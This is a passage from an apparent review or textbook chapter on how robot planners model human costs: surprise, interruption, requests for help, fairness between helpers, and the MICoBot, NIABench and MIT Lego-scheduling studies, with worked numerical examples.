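Their paper describes how a surprise can waste a robot's help. Someone making an omelette needs eggs, and a robot sets off to fetch them. The cook thinks the robot is too slow and gets the eggs instead. The team would have finished sooner if the cook had heated the pan in the meantime, but that would have required the cook to notice what the robot was doing, trust it and rearrange the work. A planner that leaves out this mental work will overestimate how well its plan will turn out.

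A planner could add the expected cost of surprise to each plan's cost. Suppose the fastest plan costs the cook 5, there is a 30% chance that the cook misreads it, and resolving the confusion costs 6. The expected total is 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.8, so a more obvious plan that costs 6 is better. Freedman and colleagues cite research on *legible* plans, which show an onlooker what the robot intends. That research found that the lowest-cost plan is often harder to interpret. The Arizona State study is only indirect evidence on surprise because it didn't vary how surprising Mary's plans were. Its conflict counts don't suggest that her unrequested help caused more conflicts.

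The cost of an interruption also depends on its timing. If Bob is counting spoonfuls of flour, a question may make him start again, at a cost of 4. Once the flour is in the bowl, the same question may cost him 1. The robot should wait unless the delay would cost him more than 3. To decide, it has to estimate his *interruptibility*, which Patel and Chernova list among the parts of a person's cost that researchers have modelled separately.

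*When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) reports a user study of two robot systems, one of which intervened more. With the more intrusive system, people who received more output from the robot rated it less usable. With the less intrusive system, more output and longer sessions were associated with less enjoyment and lower ratings of the robot's intelligence. These are correlations within each system, so they don't show that the interventions caused the poor ratings, since a robot may speak up more to people who are already struggling.

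### A benchmark for help without interruption

*Assistance Without Interruption* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot should help without ever interrupting. The robot gets no instructions, asks no questions and may not change the person's plan. It must fit its help around what the person is doing, for instance by bringing a bin while they slice an apple. The paper's benchmark, NIABench, tests this in a simulated home with four kinds of room and 118 objects.

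Each of the 2,000 training episodes contains a fixed sequence of human actions. A language model generated the episodes, and trained researchers then checked them and marked which robot action would help and at which step. The robot has to choose the step and the action together. The method that Zhang, Bai and colleagues propose, NiaRR, first shortlists 20 actions whose descriptions resemble the person's steps, then scores every combination of step and action. On seven new tasks, they compared it with several ways of prompting GPT-4, a language model released in 2023:

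| Method | Human steps saved | Tasks completed | Correct choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.9 | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| Best prompting method | 20.1 | 91.7% | 63.1% |
| NiaRR | 29.4 | 95.0% | 81.3% |

When each step has a cost of 1, the robot's helpfulness is the number of steps saved. Timing made a large difference. On a task that involved cutting a tomato, NiaRR saved 29 steps, while a version that chose the action first and then separately chose when to do it saved 19.

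These figures show how much physical work a robot can save under a rule against interrupting. The simulated person follows a script and can't be distracted, surprised or annoyed, so the figures don't show whether people would find the help mentally demanding. Zhang, Bai and colleagues aim for no added cognitive load but never measure it. They also ran two tasks with a real robot, clearing a table and fetching the bin, to demonstrate that the method could work. The benchmark hardly tests restraint either, since the robot should do nothing in only 5% of the episodes.

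An absolute ban on interruption, like other strict constraints, allows no exceptions. The robot couldn't ask Bob a five-second question that would save him ten minutes, or tell him that the pan was smoking. A high cost for interrupting would keep it quiet most of the time but still let it speak in these cases.

### When less load is worse

If a cost function penalizes all mental load, the ideal plan leaves the person with nothing to think about. That is fine when a robot does the laundry, but it can be dangerous when the person has to step in if something goes wrong, because people who have little to do stop following events and are slow to take over. In their review of related work, Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues report that researchers have documented effects of automation, good and bad, on workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

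Their own results are only weak evidence of this. Students with the proactive Mary felt slightly less aware of what to do next, but the difference was not significant. They scored significantly higher on the questions about complacency, which asked how comfortable and easy the teamwork was and how well they thought they had done. Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues count this in Mary's favour, but a person who feels comfortable during a rescue may also have stopped checking what the robot is doing.

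*Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017) points out that neglect tolerance isn't good or bad in itself. Medical staff may want a less independent system that involves them more, while someone using software to schedule meetings may not care to see how it works.

One remedy is to set a target range and penalize load above or below it. In an invented example, a robot arm packs boxes and sometimes jams. The person can watch it, pack a few of the boxes or pack half of them, which puts their load at 10, 40 or 70 on a 100-point scale. Three rules assign a cost to each choice. The first adds 0.1 per point of load. The second adds 0.1 per point outside a range of 30 to 60. The third adds 0.1 per point of load plus the expected cost of a jam. A jam has a 10% chance of happening and costs 60 if the person was only watching, or 10 if they were packing.

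| Person's role | Charge for all load | Target range | Load plus expected jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | 1 | 2 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Packs a few boxes | 4 | 0 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Packs half | 7 | 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 |

Under the first rule the person watches, and under the other two they pack a few boxes. If a better arm cuts the chance of a jam to 2%, the totals under the third rule become 2.2, 4.2 and 7.2, so the person watches under that rule too. Under the target range they still pack boxes, although there is now much less reason to.

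Another weakness of a target range is that the robot can meet it by giving the person pointless work. Riddles or email would raise a driver's mental load without telling them anything about the road. When load is low, the main concern is whether the person is following the task. Averages can also hide overload, since an hour at a load of 10 followed by ten frantic minutes at 90 averages about 21.

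Penalizing the expected harm avoids these problems, but the designer has to estimate how often the robot will need help and how much worse a disengaged person would do. If those estimates are poor, requiring a minimum amount of involvement may be safer. For example, a vehicle could have the person drive for one long stretch of every trip, which keeps them in practice and adds at most two handovers.

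## What it costs to ask a person for help

A question takes a little of Bob's attention, but a request for help can take his labour as well. Suppose a robot has to get a sealed package opened and can't use scissors. If its planner assigns no cost to Bob's labour, it might as well give him every step, since he is less likely to fail. If the planner only minimizes Bob's work, the robot attempts the cutting itself and fails. To give Bob only the right steps, the planner needs a cost for his work that it can compare with the cost of the robot's.

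The planner also has to predict whether Bob will agree, which depends on more than the effort involved. He may refuse a five-second job while he is on the phone but happily spend ten minutes on one that interests him. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) compared ways for a street robot to ask passers-by for help. People were significantly more willing when the robot made the request playful than when it presented the job as work. Effort still mattered, since two participants refused to push a stuck robot because it looked too strenuous.

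### How MICoBot divides the work

The MICoBot system, which Yu and colleagues describe in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, starts from a fixed sequence of steps and decides who should do each one. Its cost calculation has four parts:

1. **Expected time.** The robot's estimate comes from simulated attempts and includes failures. If it succeeds 75% of the time in 40 time steps and otherwise gives up after 120, its expected time is 60. The system assumes that the person never fails. A language model estimates how long they need with everything within reach, and the system adds their walking time.
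2. **Human effort.** The system multiplies the person's time by a factor α, which sets how much more their effort is worth than the robot's.
3. **Agreement.** A language model estimates from the conversation so far how likely the person is to agree. The system divides the person's cost by this probability, p.
4. **Constraints.** The planner keeps to what Bob has said about who does which step. If no plan can, it drops the most recent constraint and the robot explains what it can't do.

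With T_R and T_H for the robot's and the person's expected times, the costs of a step are

cost if the robot does it = T_R

cost if the person does it = α × T_H / p

The planner chooses the allocation with the lowest total cost over the remaining steps. Suppose a step would take the robot 60 time steps and Bob 20, and α is 2. At an 80% chance of agreement, Bob's cost is 2 × 20 / 0.8 = 50, so the robot asks him. At 50%, his cost is 80, so the robot does the step itself. The two costs are equal when the chance of agreement, p, is two thirds.

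The choice of α matters at least as much as the estimate of p. The trials with real people used an α of 10, which would raise Bob's cost to 250 even at 80%. The same α applies to every step, so a minute of scrubbing is assigned the same cost as a minute of holding a ribbon. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that effort needs a better definition than time.

### What dividing by the probability assumes

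Dividing by p gives the right expected cost in one situation, where the robot keeps asking until Bob agrees and his chance of agreeing is p each time, whatever he said before. On average, the robot asks 1/p times, so if each request costs α × T_H, the expected total is α × T_H / p. At 50%, that is two requests at 40 each. But Bob only does the job once, so the formula counts a refusal as if it were as much work as the job.

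Saying no usually takes a few seconds. Suppose that a request costs r, whatever the answer, and that the robot does the step itself if Bob refuses. The expected cost of asking is then

r + p × α × T_H + (1 − p) × T_R

If r is 4, which is two time steps of Bob's attention at α = 2, the costs are as follows:

| Chance that Bob agrees | Dividing by the probability | One request, then the robot acts | Robot acts without asking |
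|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 48 | 60 |
| 50% | 80 | 54 | 60 |
| 25% | 160 | 59 | 60 |

Under the second rule, the robot should ask whenever p is above 20%, because a refusal leaves it only slightly worse off than not asking.

The assumption that requests are independent can fail too. If half the people in a building always agree and half never do, a stranger has a 50% chance of agreeing, but someone who has just refused will refuse again. MICoBot partly corrects for this by re-estimating p during the conversation. In one trial, the estimate fell to 5% after two refusals, then rose to 80% after the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors and the person agreed to its next two requests.

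The formula is more awkward when the robot can't do the step at all, because the robot's expected time is then the time limit for an attempt, which is finite. If the limit is 200 time steps and Bob's work costs 40, the formula assigns the step to the robot whenever p is below 20%, so the robot attempts a step it can't do because Bob seems reluctant.

The formula does discourage a robot from pestering people who don't want to help. A separate cost for an unwelcome request would do this more explicitly, and the probability would then be used only for prediction.

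### MICoBot's trials

Yu and colleagues tested MICoBot with 18 people in a mock apartment, six on each of three tasks. Participants sat on a couch and could do their own work while a mobile robot with an arm worked on the other side of a coffee table. In random order, each person did the task once with MICoBot and once with a language model that divided the steps itself. The language model was given the value of α and a list of the robot's skills, but no estimates of how well the robot performed them.

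| Task | Steps the robot can't do | Success: MICoBot, language model | Person's average effort: MICoBot, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a package and pour it into a bowl | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6, 5 of 6 | 48 s, 37 s |
| Assemble a toy car | 4 of 8 | 4 of 6, 0 of 6 | 197 s, 21 s |
| Pack a gift box | 3 of 8 | 4 of 6, 0 of 6 | 38 s, 13 s |

Overall, MICoBot succeeded in 78% of trials and the language model in 28%, a statistically significant difference. MICoBot completed 94% of the steps, compared with 58%. Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred MICoBot, even though it took about four times as much of their effort (94 seconds on average, compared with 23). Its average satisfaction rating was 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5. People evidently don't always prefer the robot that asks least of them, at least when that robot fails. On the package task, where both usually succeeded, the satisfaction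 ratings were almost the same (3.8 and 3.7).

The language model failed mainly because it assigned the robot steps it couldn't do. Yu and colleagues also checked whether MICoBot did better only because people did more of the work. They calculated how well a random division of the steps would do with the same share of human work, if the person always agreed and the robot's skills never failed. MICoBot still did significantly better. This is good evidence that a robot should take its own limits into account, but little evidence about whether dividing by p is the right way to account for reluctance.

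The simulations test that more directly. They used a version of the package task with simulated people who had a 0%, 30%, 70% or 100% chance of helping and spoke in a positive or negative mood. Each version of the system had 80 trials:

| Version | Successes out of 80 | Share of steps done by the person |
|---|---|---|
| MICoBot | 51 | 25% |
| MICoBot without the estimate of p | 50 | 28% |
| MICoBot, only the robot starts conversations | 46 | 23% |
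| MICoBot, discussing only small individual steps | 38 | 16% |
| Random division | 38 | 42% |
| Language model | 36 | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30 | 32% |
| MICoBot, only the person starts conversations | 4 | 4% |

Without its estimate of the person's willingness to help, MICoBot had one fewer success in 80, and the person's share of the work rose slightly. Letting the robot ask for help mattered much more. The reinforcement learning system was at a disadvantage because it had trained only with simulated people who always agreed.

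The accuracy of the estimate is also less certain than it looks. Across 33 estimates from six of the real trials, the average error was 0.11. But Yu and colleagues measured the error against the share of requests the person had accepted so far. The comparison shows that the estimate summarises past answers well, but does not test whether it predicts the next one.

In the real trials, participants initially accepted 55% of MICoBot's requests, and 86% after negotiation. One reluctant participant agreed to open the package after the robot offered to fetch the scissors. Such an offer changes the job as well as the person's willingness to do it, which is another reason not to treat repeated requests as independent. Some of the rise may also come from people giving in to end the conversation. A planner that records only whether people agreed can't distinguish them from people persuaded by a fair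 offer.

### Predicting who will help

*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability of help from data about how busy people are and how often the robot has asked them. In the study, 140 people played a computer technician in a virtual office with 31 rooms. While they hurried between jobs, a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They led it there in 29% of cases, clicked "Can't Help" in 21% and ignored it in 45%. In the remaining cases they helped inaccurately or by mistake.

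The model that Nanavati and colleagues fitted is

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bq

Here h is the person's underlying helpfulness, which averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Busyness b is the shortest time in which they could reach their next job divided by the time they have, and it is 0 during a break. The last quantity, q, is the share of the robot's last five encounters with the person in which it asked for help. For someone with seven times as long as they need (b = 1/7), the formula gives these probabilities:

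| Person | On a break | Busy, asked one time in five | Busy, asked every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation less helpful | 8% | 3% | 1% |
| Average | 49% | 24% | 11% |
| One standard deviation more helpful | 92% | 78% | 58% |

The model multiplies the frequency of requests, q, by how busy the person is, so frequent requests make no difference during a break. The full model correctly predicted 78% of responses from people whose data had not been used to fit it. A model using only the person's helpfulness was right 71% of the time, and one using only the circumstances was right 70% of the time, barely better than always predicting a refusal (69%).

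The robot can't observe h, so it starts with the average and revises its estimate after each response. Its planner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the right room and loses 0.2 for each request, whatever the answer. Without help, the robot picks one of the 31 rooms at random. For a single encounter, asking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of help is above about 21%. The planner may also ask someone less likely to help in order to learn how helpful they are.

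In a test with 100 more people, the robot met each person 20 times per session. With the full model, it asked for help 7.8 times on average and received 3.9 refusals. With the two simpler models, it asked 9.6 and 10.4 times and received 6.4 and 6.9 refusals. Its score was about 1.5 times as high with the full model, partly because each request lowered the score and it made fewer of them. It also reached slightly more of the right rooms, but that difference was not significant.

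The office planner assigns a cost to the request but not to the labour that follows, so leading the robot across the building costs no more than ignoring it. MICoBot includes the cost of labour but has no separate cost for the request. A robot that asks for help needs both. The office results come from a game, where leading a robot takes only a few key presses, so they are a better guide to the kind of model to use than to its exact numbers.

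A real planner would have to account for distance, among other things. Rosenthal and Veloso (2021), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed potential helpers about how far they would travel, when the robot could interrupt them and how often they would help. They used the answers in a planner that compares waiting for a passer-by with going to find someone in an office.

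A willing person may still give poor help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot to predict how much new ground it would cover after an operator stepped in. They report that it explored more efficiently, made fewer unnecessary requests and supported novices better without making experts perform worse. But their training score doesn't account for the operator's effort. Progress without help earns 1 point per time step, while a request that leads to even slight progress earns at least 6. The score penalises useless requests, so the robot learns when help works, but not whether the benefit justifies the operator's effort.

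When several machines share one helper, answering one can delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes the cost of sharing the person when it sets priorities, and lets an agent find the missing information itself after asking. If Bob is already freeing a vacuum cleaner, the kitchen robot should add the expected wait to the cost of asking him.

### People who don't ask

People can be reluctant to ask for help as well as to give it. San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, had 20 people build a puzzle with a robot arm and hid one of the 32 pieces in a cardboard box. Participants could say "NEED HELP" at any time to reach a human assistant outside the room, who could not see them.

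Participants took 2.1 minutes on average to ask for help after realising that they needed it, and two never asked. Two participants failed to finish the puzzle, and two others finished it without the missing piece. In interviews, 13 said they feared bothering the assistant and seven feared being judged. Many expected to feel more comfortable asking a robot, but none received help from one in the study, so this is evidence only of what people expect.

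A robot that waits for Bob to ask may therefore leave him stuck, and it shouldn't treat his silence as a sign that the job is easy for him. If declining an offer of help takes him 10 seconds, and accepting it when he is stuck saves him two minutes, the offer is worth making when the chance that he is stuck is above about 8%. This estimate leaves out the annoyance of a premature offer, which worried nine participants. Seven would have preferred hints to complete help.

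### Work for the most obliging person

A robot that learns who is likely to agree to help may keep asking the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women in particular, because women tend to be more helpful or are more strongly expected to be. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly.

Suppose Bob and his flatmate Anna can each do a job in 20 time steps, with α = 2. Anna agrees to 90% of requests and Bob to 30%. Dividing by the probability of agreement gives a cost of 44 for Anna and 133 for Bob, although the job takes the same effort from both. Counting requests and labour separately doesn't solve the problem. If a request costs 4 and the robot does any refused job itself at a cost of 60, the expected costs are 46 for Anna and 58 for Bob, so the robot still asks Anna. The next table uses the same costs to compare three rules over 12 jobs, with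 one request per job.

| Rule | Requests to Anna, Bob | Jobs done by Anna, Bob, robot | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask the more willing person | 12, 0 | 10.8, 0, 1.2 | 552 |
| Equal requests | 6, 6 | 5.4, 1.8, 4.8 | 624 |
| Equal work | 3, 9 | 2.7, 2.7, 6.6 | 660 |

If the robot asks them in turn, Anna still does three times as much work as Bob. Splitting the work equally costs about 20% more than always asking Anna, but less than the 720 it would cost the robot to do everything. But it means asking Bob nine times, and he refuses most of those requests. In the office data, frequent requests also made busy people less likely to agree.

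A planner could balance two people's workloads with a penalty for uneven effort, like HATP's. Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, measure unevenness by how far a team member's number of jobs or distance travelled is from an equal share. In their experiments, people preferred to work with robot teams that divided jobs or effort evenly, even when this could be less efficient. Each team had one person and several robots, so the results don't show how two people would want a robot to divide work between them.

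Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, studied that question with a simulated robot that assigned cookie-decorating jobs to a participant and a teammate, a program that participants believed was a person. A rule that equalised the two workers' contributions, adjusted for skill and preference, scored only 3.3 out of 7 for overall fairness, compared with 2.7 for a purely efficient rule. The most skilled participants wanted more of the jobs they did best.

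Chang and colleagues then tried a rule based on *equity*, under which a more capable person should get more of the work they like. Participants thought this rule accounted for preferences more fairly than the efficient rule (5.1 compared with 3.7), but rated the two about equally fair overall (5.0 and 4.9). Teams also decorated slightly fewer cookies under the equity rule. The two studies had only six and seven participants, and in the second the participant was always the more capable worker, so there are no ratings from the less capable one.

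None of these rules accounts for why someone refuses. Bob may be lazy, or he may have a bad back, which would make giving him an equal number of jobs unfair. The planner should balance the costs to each person, assign a higher cost to Bob's lifting, and let Anna limit requests so she doesn't have to keep refusing. In an office, the employer could make helping the robot part of someone's paid job. One participant in the virtual office similarly suggested that the robot should ask the employees responsible for it.

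## Experiments on robots that follow people's preferences

In the cookie-decorating study by Chang and colleagues, participants noticed when a rule took account of what they liked doing, but they rated it no fairer overall. Planners with human-centric costs are based on the assumption that a plan closer to a person's preferences serves that person better. Testing this requires the same people to do the same job with a robot that follows their preferences and with one that doesn't. Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) ran such a test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), along with two related experiments, and reported them in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*.

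### Following, ignoring and opposing a preference

In all three experiments, a participant, a mobile robot and a human assistant (played by an experimenter) assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Someone had to fetch each kit from a station and check its contents before it could be built. The people could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch. A scheduling program called Tercio used the participant's speed, measured in a training round, to work out who should do what and when.

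For the preference experiment, participants said whether they would rather fetch or build, and 14 of 18 chose building. Each person then worked under three schedules in random order:

- Positive: at most one task of the type they didn't prefer.
- Neutral: the program ignored their preference.
- Negative: at most one task of the type they preferred.

The three schedules took about the same time, and the researchers didn't tell participants that they would differ. (The paper gives the sample as 17 in some places and 18 in others, and its statistics fit 17.)

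At the end, participants were more willing to work again with a robot that followed their preferences than with one that didn't know them. They also preferred the uninformed robot to one that scheduled against their preferences (p < 0.001 for both). But the questions described each policy in words, for instance "If the robot scheduled me to complete the tasks I preferred", so the answers may reflect what people think they would want more than how the sessions felt.

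The ratings that participants gave straight after each session are a better test, and they are less favourable. Participants felt that the robot liked them more in the neutral condition than in the negative one. But *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences* (Gombolay, Huang and Shah, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that participants felt more strongly that the robot did not understand their goals when it followed their preferences than when it opposed them. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.048).

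The amount of work participants did may explain this. They worked for an average of 373 seconds under the positive schedule, 345 under the neutral one and 448 under the negative one (p = 0.009 for the overall difference). The assistant usually built faster than participants, so an efficient schedule had the assistant build and the participant fetch. Opposing a participant's wish to build therefore kept them busier. The gap between the positive and negative schedules was about 0.7 standard deviations. The paper reports a one-tailed p = 0.04 for this gap, but an ordinary two-tailed test gives about 0.08.

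Ratings also tended to rise with the amount of work on 16 of the 21 questions. The correlation was significant for four of them, including satisfaction with the team and willingness to work with the robot next time. These correlations were between 0.27 and 0.31, so workload accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in those ratings. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so they designed another experiment to test it.

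### Preferred work and idle time

The new experiment varied preference and workload separately. Its 18 participants each worked under four schedules of about equal length. In each schedule, they did either only tasks they preferred or only tasks of the other type, and they were busy for either a typical amount of time or about half that.

Both factors affected the ratings. These are the p-values for some of the statements:

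| Statement | Busy or idle | Preferred tasks or not |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was trustworthy | 0.002 | 0.096 |
| The robot and I trust each other | < 0.001 | 0.170 |
| I was satisfied with the team's performance | < 0.001 | 0.004 |
| I would work with the robot next time | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| The team collaborated well | 0.011 | < 0.001 |
| The team took the least time possible | 0.012 | 0.012 |

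In the paper's table, being busy significantly improved 12 of the 21 ratings and having preferred tasks improved 10, though the paper's text swaps the two counts. Chance alone would produce about one significant result for each, so both effects are probably real. However, the paper reports no average ratings for this experiment, and p-values don't show which effect was larger.

The schedule also affected participants' sense of time. All four schedules took about equally long, but participants agreed most strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible when they were busy with tasks they preferred (p < 0.004).

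Gombolay and colleagues conclude that giving people tasks they prefer may do more harm than giving them tasks they like less, if it also leaves them idle for longer. This goes further than their test, because the paper doesn't report a direct comparison between the two schedules, out of four, that represent this choice. Invented costs show why that comparison matters. Suppose a schedule lasts ten minutes, the person works for either eight minutes or four, preferred work costs 1 per minute and disliked work costs 2.

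| Schedule | Idleness costs 0 | Idleness costs 2.5 | Idleness costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred work, busy | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Preferred work, often idle | 4 | 19 | 28 |
| Disliked work, busy | 16 | 21 | 24 |
| Disliked work, often idle | 8 | 23 | 32 |

The last two columns both fit the experiment, because being busy is better than being idle and preferred work is better than disliked work. But at 2.5 the person would rather have preferred work with long waits than be busy with disliked work, and at 4 they would rather be busy. Let p, d and n be the costs per minute of preferred work, disliked work and idleness. When the busy schedule contains twice as much work, busy disliked work is better only if

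n − d > d − p

This means that people must prefer disliked work to idleness more strongly than they prefer their favorite work to disliked work. Nobody has shown that this was true of the Lego builders, so the conclusion about preferred tasks and idle time is a plausible interpretation of the results, but it was not measured.

The results count against giving the no-op zero cost. The lowest-cost schedule in the first column leaves the person idle most of the time, but participants gave better ratings when they were busy. These ratings are better evidence for assigning a cost to idleness than the worry that help makes people lazy, though they cover only waiting in a laboratory for the next instruction.

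People may instead have minded contributing little. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that workers want to be important members of their team. A cost function would then need a term for the person's share of the work instead of their idle minutes. For example, if a missing kit stops the whole team for five minutes, idle time rises but nobody's share changes. The researchers also caution that tired workers may welcome idle time, and that an extremely heavy workload could be worse than a light one.

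### How much efficiency to give up

A planner can include preferences by giving them a weight. In the 2017 version of the formula, it minimises

α × g − (1 − α) × (number of preferred tasks given to the person)

where g measures inefficiency, for example by the length of the schedule, and α is between 0 and 1. If g is in seconds and α is 0.02, one more preferred task is worth a delay of 49 seconds. The researchers found it difficult to tune α for people who worked at different speeds, so they limited the number of tasks of each type instead.

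Their experiments can't provide a value for α either, because each participant's schedules took about the same time and nobody had to finish later to get a preferred task. The 2015 report suggests that people may care less about their preferences when these make the team less efficient, but testing this would require schedules that take different amounts of time.

An earlier MIT experiment did let it vary, although the preference at stake was having a say in the schedule. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had 24 people do the Lego task under three arrangements. Average times are in seconds:

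| Who assigned the tasks | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, for the whole team | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant for themselves, robot for the others | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot, for the whole team | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Participants were more willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks than when they shared the assigning with it (p < 0.001) or did it all themselves (p < 0.01). The researchers had expected people to like the shared arrangement best. They concluded that people would rather be part of an efficient team than have a role in scheduling.

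Another possible explanation is that participants were glad to avoid a tedious planning exercise, which is an interaction cost, and did not care much about the team's speed. When the robot assigned all the tasks, it saved 347 seconds, 285 from scheduling and only 62 from faster assembly. The researchers had also told participants to keep the total time short, which gave them a reason to favour the fastest arrangement.

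A single α for everyone would not suit some of the participants who disagreed with the majority. One called taking the thinking away from workers "soul-sucking", and another wanted to choose the tasks that were more fun, even if the job took slightly longer.

In this experiment, idle time was not significantly correlated with how participants ranked the three arrangements (r = 0.125, p = 0.367). This seems to conflict with the later result from 2017, but the 2017 experiment gives better evidence of idle time's effect because here idle time varied along with speed and authority.

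When participants chose only their own tasks, they tended to pick ones that didn't depend on a teammate finishing first. In 58% of cases, they had more of this independent work than the robot would have given them, compared with 38% when they scheduled everyone (one-tailed p = 0.043). If people do value independence, a cost for each task can't represent it, because a task's independence depends on how it relates to the other tasks. HATP's penalty for too many points of synchronisation is closer to what a planner would need.

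A longer paper with the same title, also by Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, added 24 people who worked with a human in the robot's role. This partner pretended to write the schedules that Tercio produced. Authority over the schedule affected only two of the 21 ratings in these teams, compared with nine in the teams with a robot. So a robot's standing with its teammates seems to depend more on whether it can organise the work than a human's does.

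When people chose their own tasks, they also took on about 12% more work with a robot partner than the automatic schedule gave them, and about 11% less with the human partner (p = 0.003 for the difference). A robot that learned costs from these choices might infer that its presence made people enjoy the work. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that the cause is instead the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate how long their own tasks will take and overestimate how long other people's will. If they are right, the extra work reflects a bias, and the robot shouldn't treat it as a preference.

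### Losing track of the team

People who leave the schedule to a robot may know less about what is going on. The remaining experiment in the 2017 paper tested their *situational awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Twenty people were divided among the same three arrangements, and each had three minutes to study the finished schedule.

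About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped the team and asked the participant what each member was doing and had done. The score counts mistakes, so lower is better. If the robot is fetching kit B and the participant answers kit E, that counts as two mistakes, one for naming the wrong task and one for leaving out the right one.

| Who assigned the tasks | Mistakes about current tasks | Mistakes about all past tasks |
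|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

People made significantly more mistakes about current tasks when the robot assigned everything than when they shared that job with it (p < 0.014), a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. When the robot assigned everything, they also made more mistakes about past tasks than people who had scheduled the whole team themselves (p < 0.016). The other differences in the table were not significant, and the averages are imprecise because each group had only about seven people. Participants were less confident that they knew the team's current actions when the robot had full authority than when they did (p = 0.005).

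The arrangement that people liked best in the 2014 experiment was therefore the one in which they knew least about the team. A planner could add the expected harm from this lack of knowledge to the cost, as in the example of the jamming robot arm. Full robot authority saved 122 seconds compared with sharing the job. If the robot fails with probability q, and a person who has lost track then needs L extra seconds to recover, sharing the job is faster on average when qL is more than 122. When L is ten minutes, this means the robot fails on more than about 20% of jobs.

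The experiment doesn't provide a value for L, because it ended with the questions and nobody had to take over. Gombolay and colleagues recommend leaving the main authority with the person when they are likely to need to intervene, or when a poor intervention would have serious consequences. Displaying the robot's plan might also keep people informed, with fewer drawbacks than making them do the scheduling, but the experiment didn't test this.

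### Preferring to lead or to follow

The MIT robot had a fixed amount of authority in each session. A group at the University of Waterloo has built a planner that adjusts it to the person. Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, in *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes*, describe a task in which a person and a robot fill boxes with coloured objects according to a pattern that the person has memorised. Either of them can assign objects to the other by putting them on a tray. In simplified form, the planner uses these costs for each task:

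cost of assigning it to the person = f × t_H + (1 − f) × c_f

cost of leaving it to the robot = t_R + e × c_e

t_H and t_R are the times the human and the robot need. The robot estimates f, the person's preference for following (0 for a firm leader, 1 for a firm follower), and e, their error rate. The penalty c_f applies when the robot gives orders to someone who wants to lead, and c_e applies when it leaves an error-prone person without instructions.

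Suppose the task takes the person 20 seconds and the robot 30, c_f is 60, c_e is 50 and the person makes mistakes 10% of the time. The robot's cost is then 35. The person's cost is 20 for a firm follower and 60 for a firm leader, and it is lower than the robot's when f is above 0.625. If the error rate rises to 70%, the robot's cost becomes 65, so assigning the task to the person has the lower cost even with a firm leader. An instruction specifies which object comes next, so the person is less likely to make a mistake.

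Oddly, the cost for a firm leader is always c_f, however long the task takes, so ordering them to do a five-second job adds the same cost as ordering them to do a five-minute one. At that stage, the planner was tested only in simulation.

In *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024) then tested the approach with 48 people, who did a total of 144 tasks with a real mobile robot. The researchers report that the planner achieved both its aims, good team performance and a positive view of the robot. Their workload hypothesis compared working with the robot to working alone, and their trust hypothesis concerned change during the session. Neither comparison separates the benefit of adapting to a preference from the benefit of having a helpful robot at all. A companion paper, *To Lead or to Follow?* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Smith and Dautenhahn, 2024), covers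 the robot's side of the collaboration.

An earlier study by the group is more directly relevant to the weight for efficiency. It compared a robot that put the person's objectives first, one that put its own first, and one that balanced the two. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues reported that people's views of the balanced robot did not differ significantly from their views of the robot that put the person first. That suggests a designer can give efficiency some weight without annoying people, though a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no difference.

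The studies that Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues review don't establish a general rule for whether the person or the robot should lead. In one assembly study, participants wanted to keep control of the decisions, unlike the Lego builders at MIT. In a warehouse study, people picked more items when they led the robot and made fewer mistakes when they followed it, so even the efficient choice depends on whether the cost function measures speed or errors.

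In a household study from the same review, participants said they preferred a less autonomous robot, but when a robot brought biscuits from the kitchen to the living room, they leaned towards the fully autonomous version. The researchers attributed the change to comfort and saved effort. A planner that fixed its costs from the participants' stated preference would have made them do more of the work than they turned out to want.

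### A robot that fits in with spoken requests

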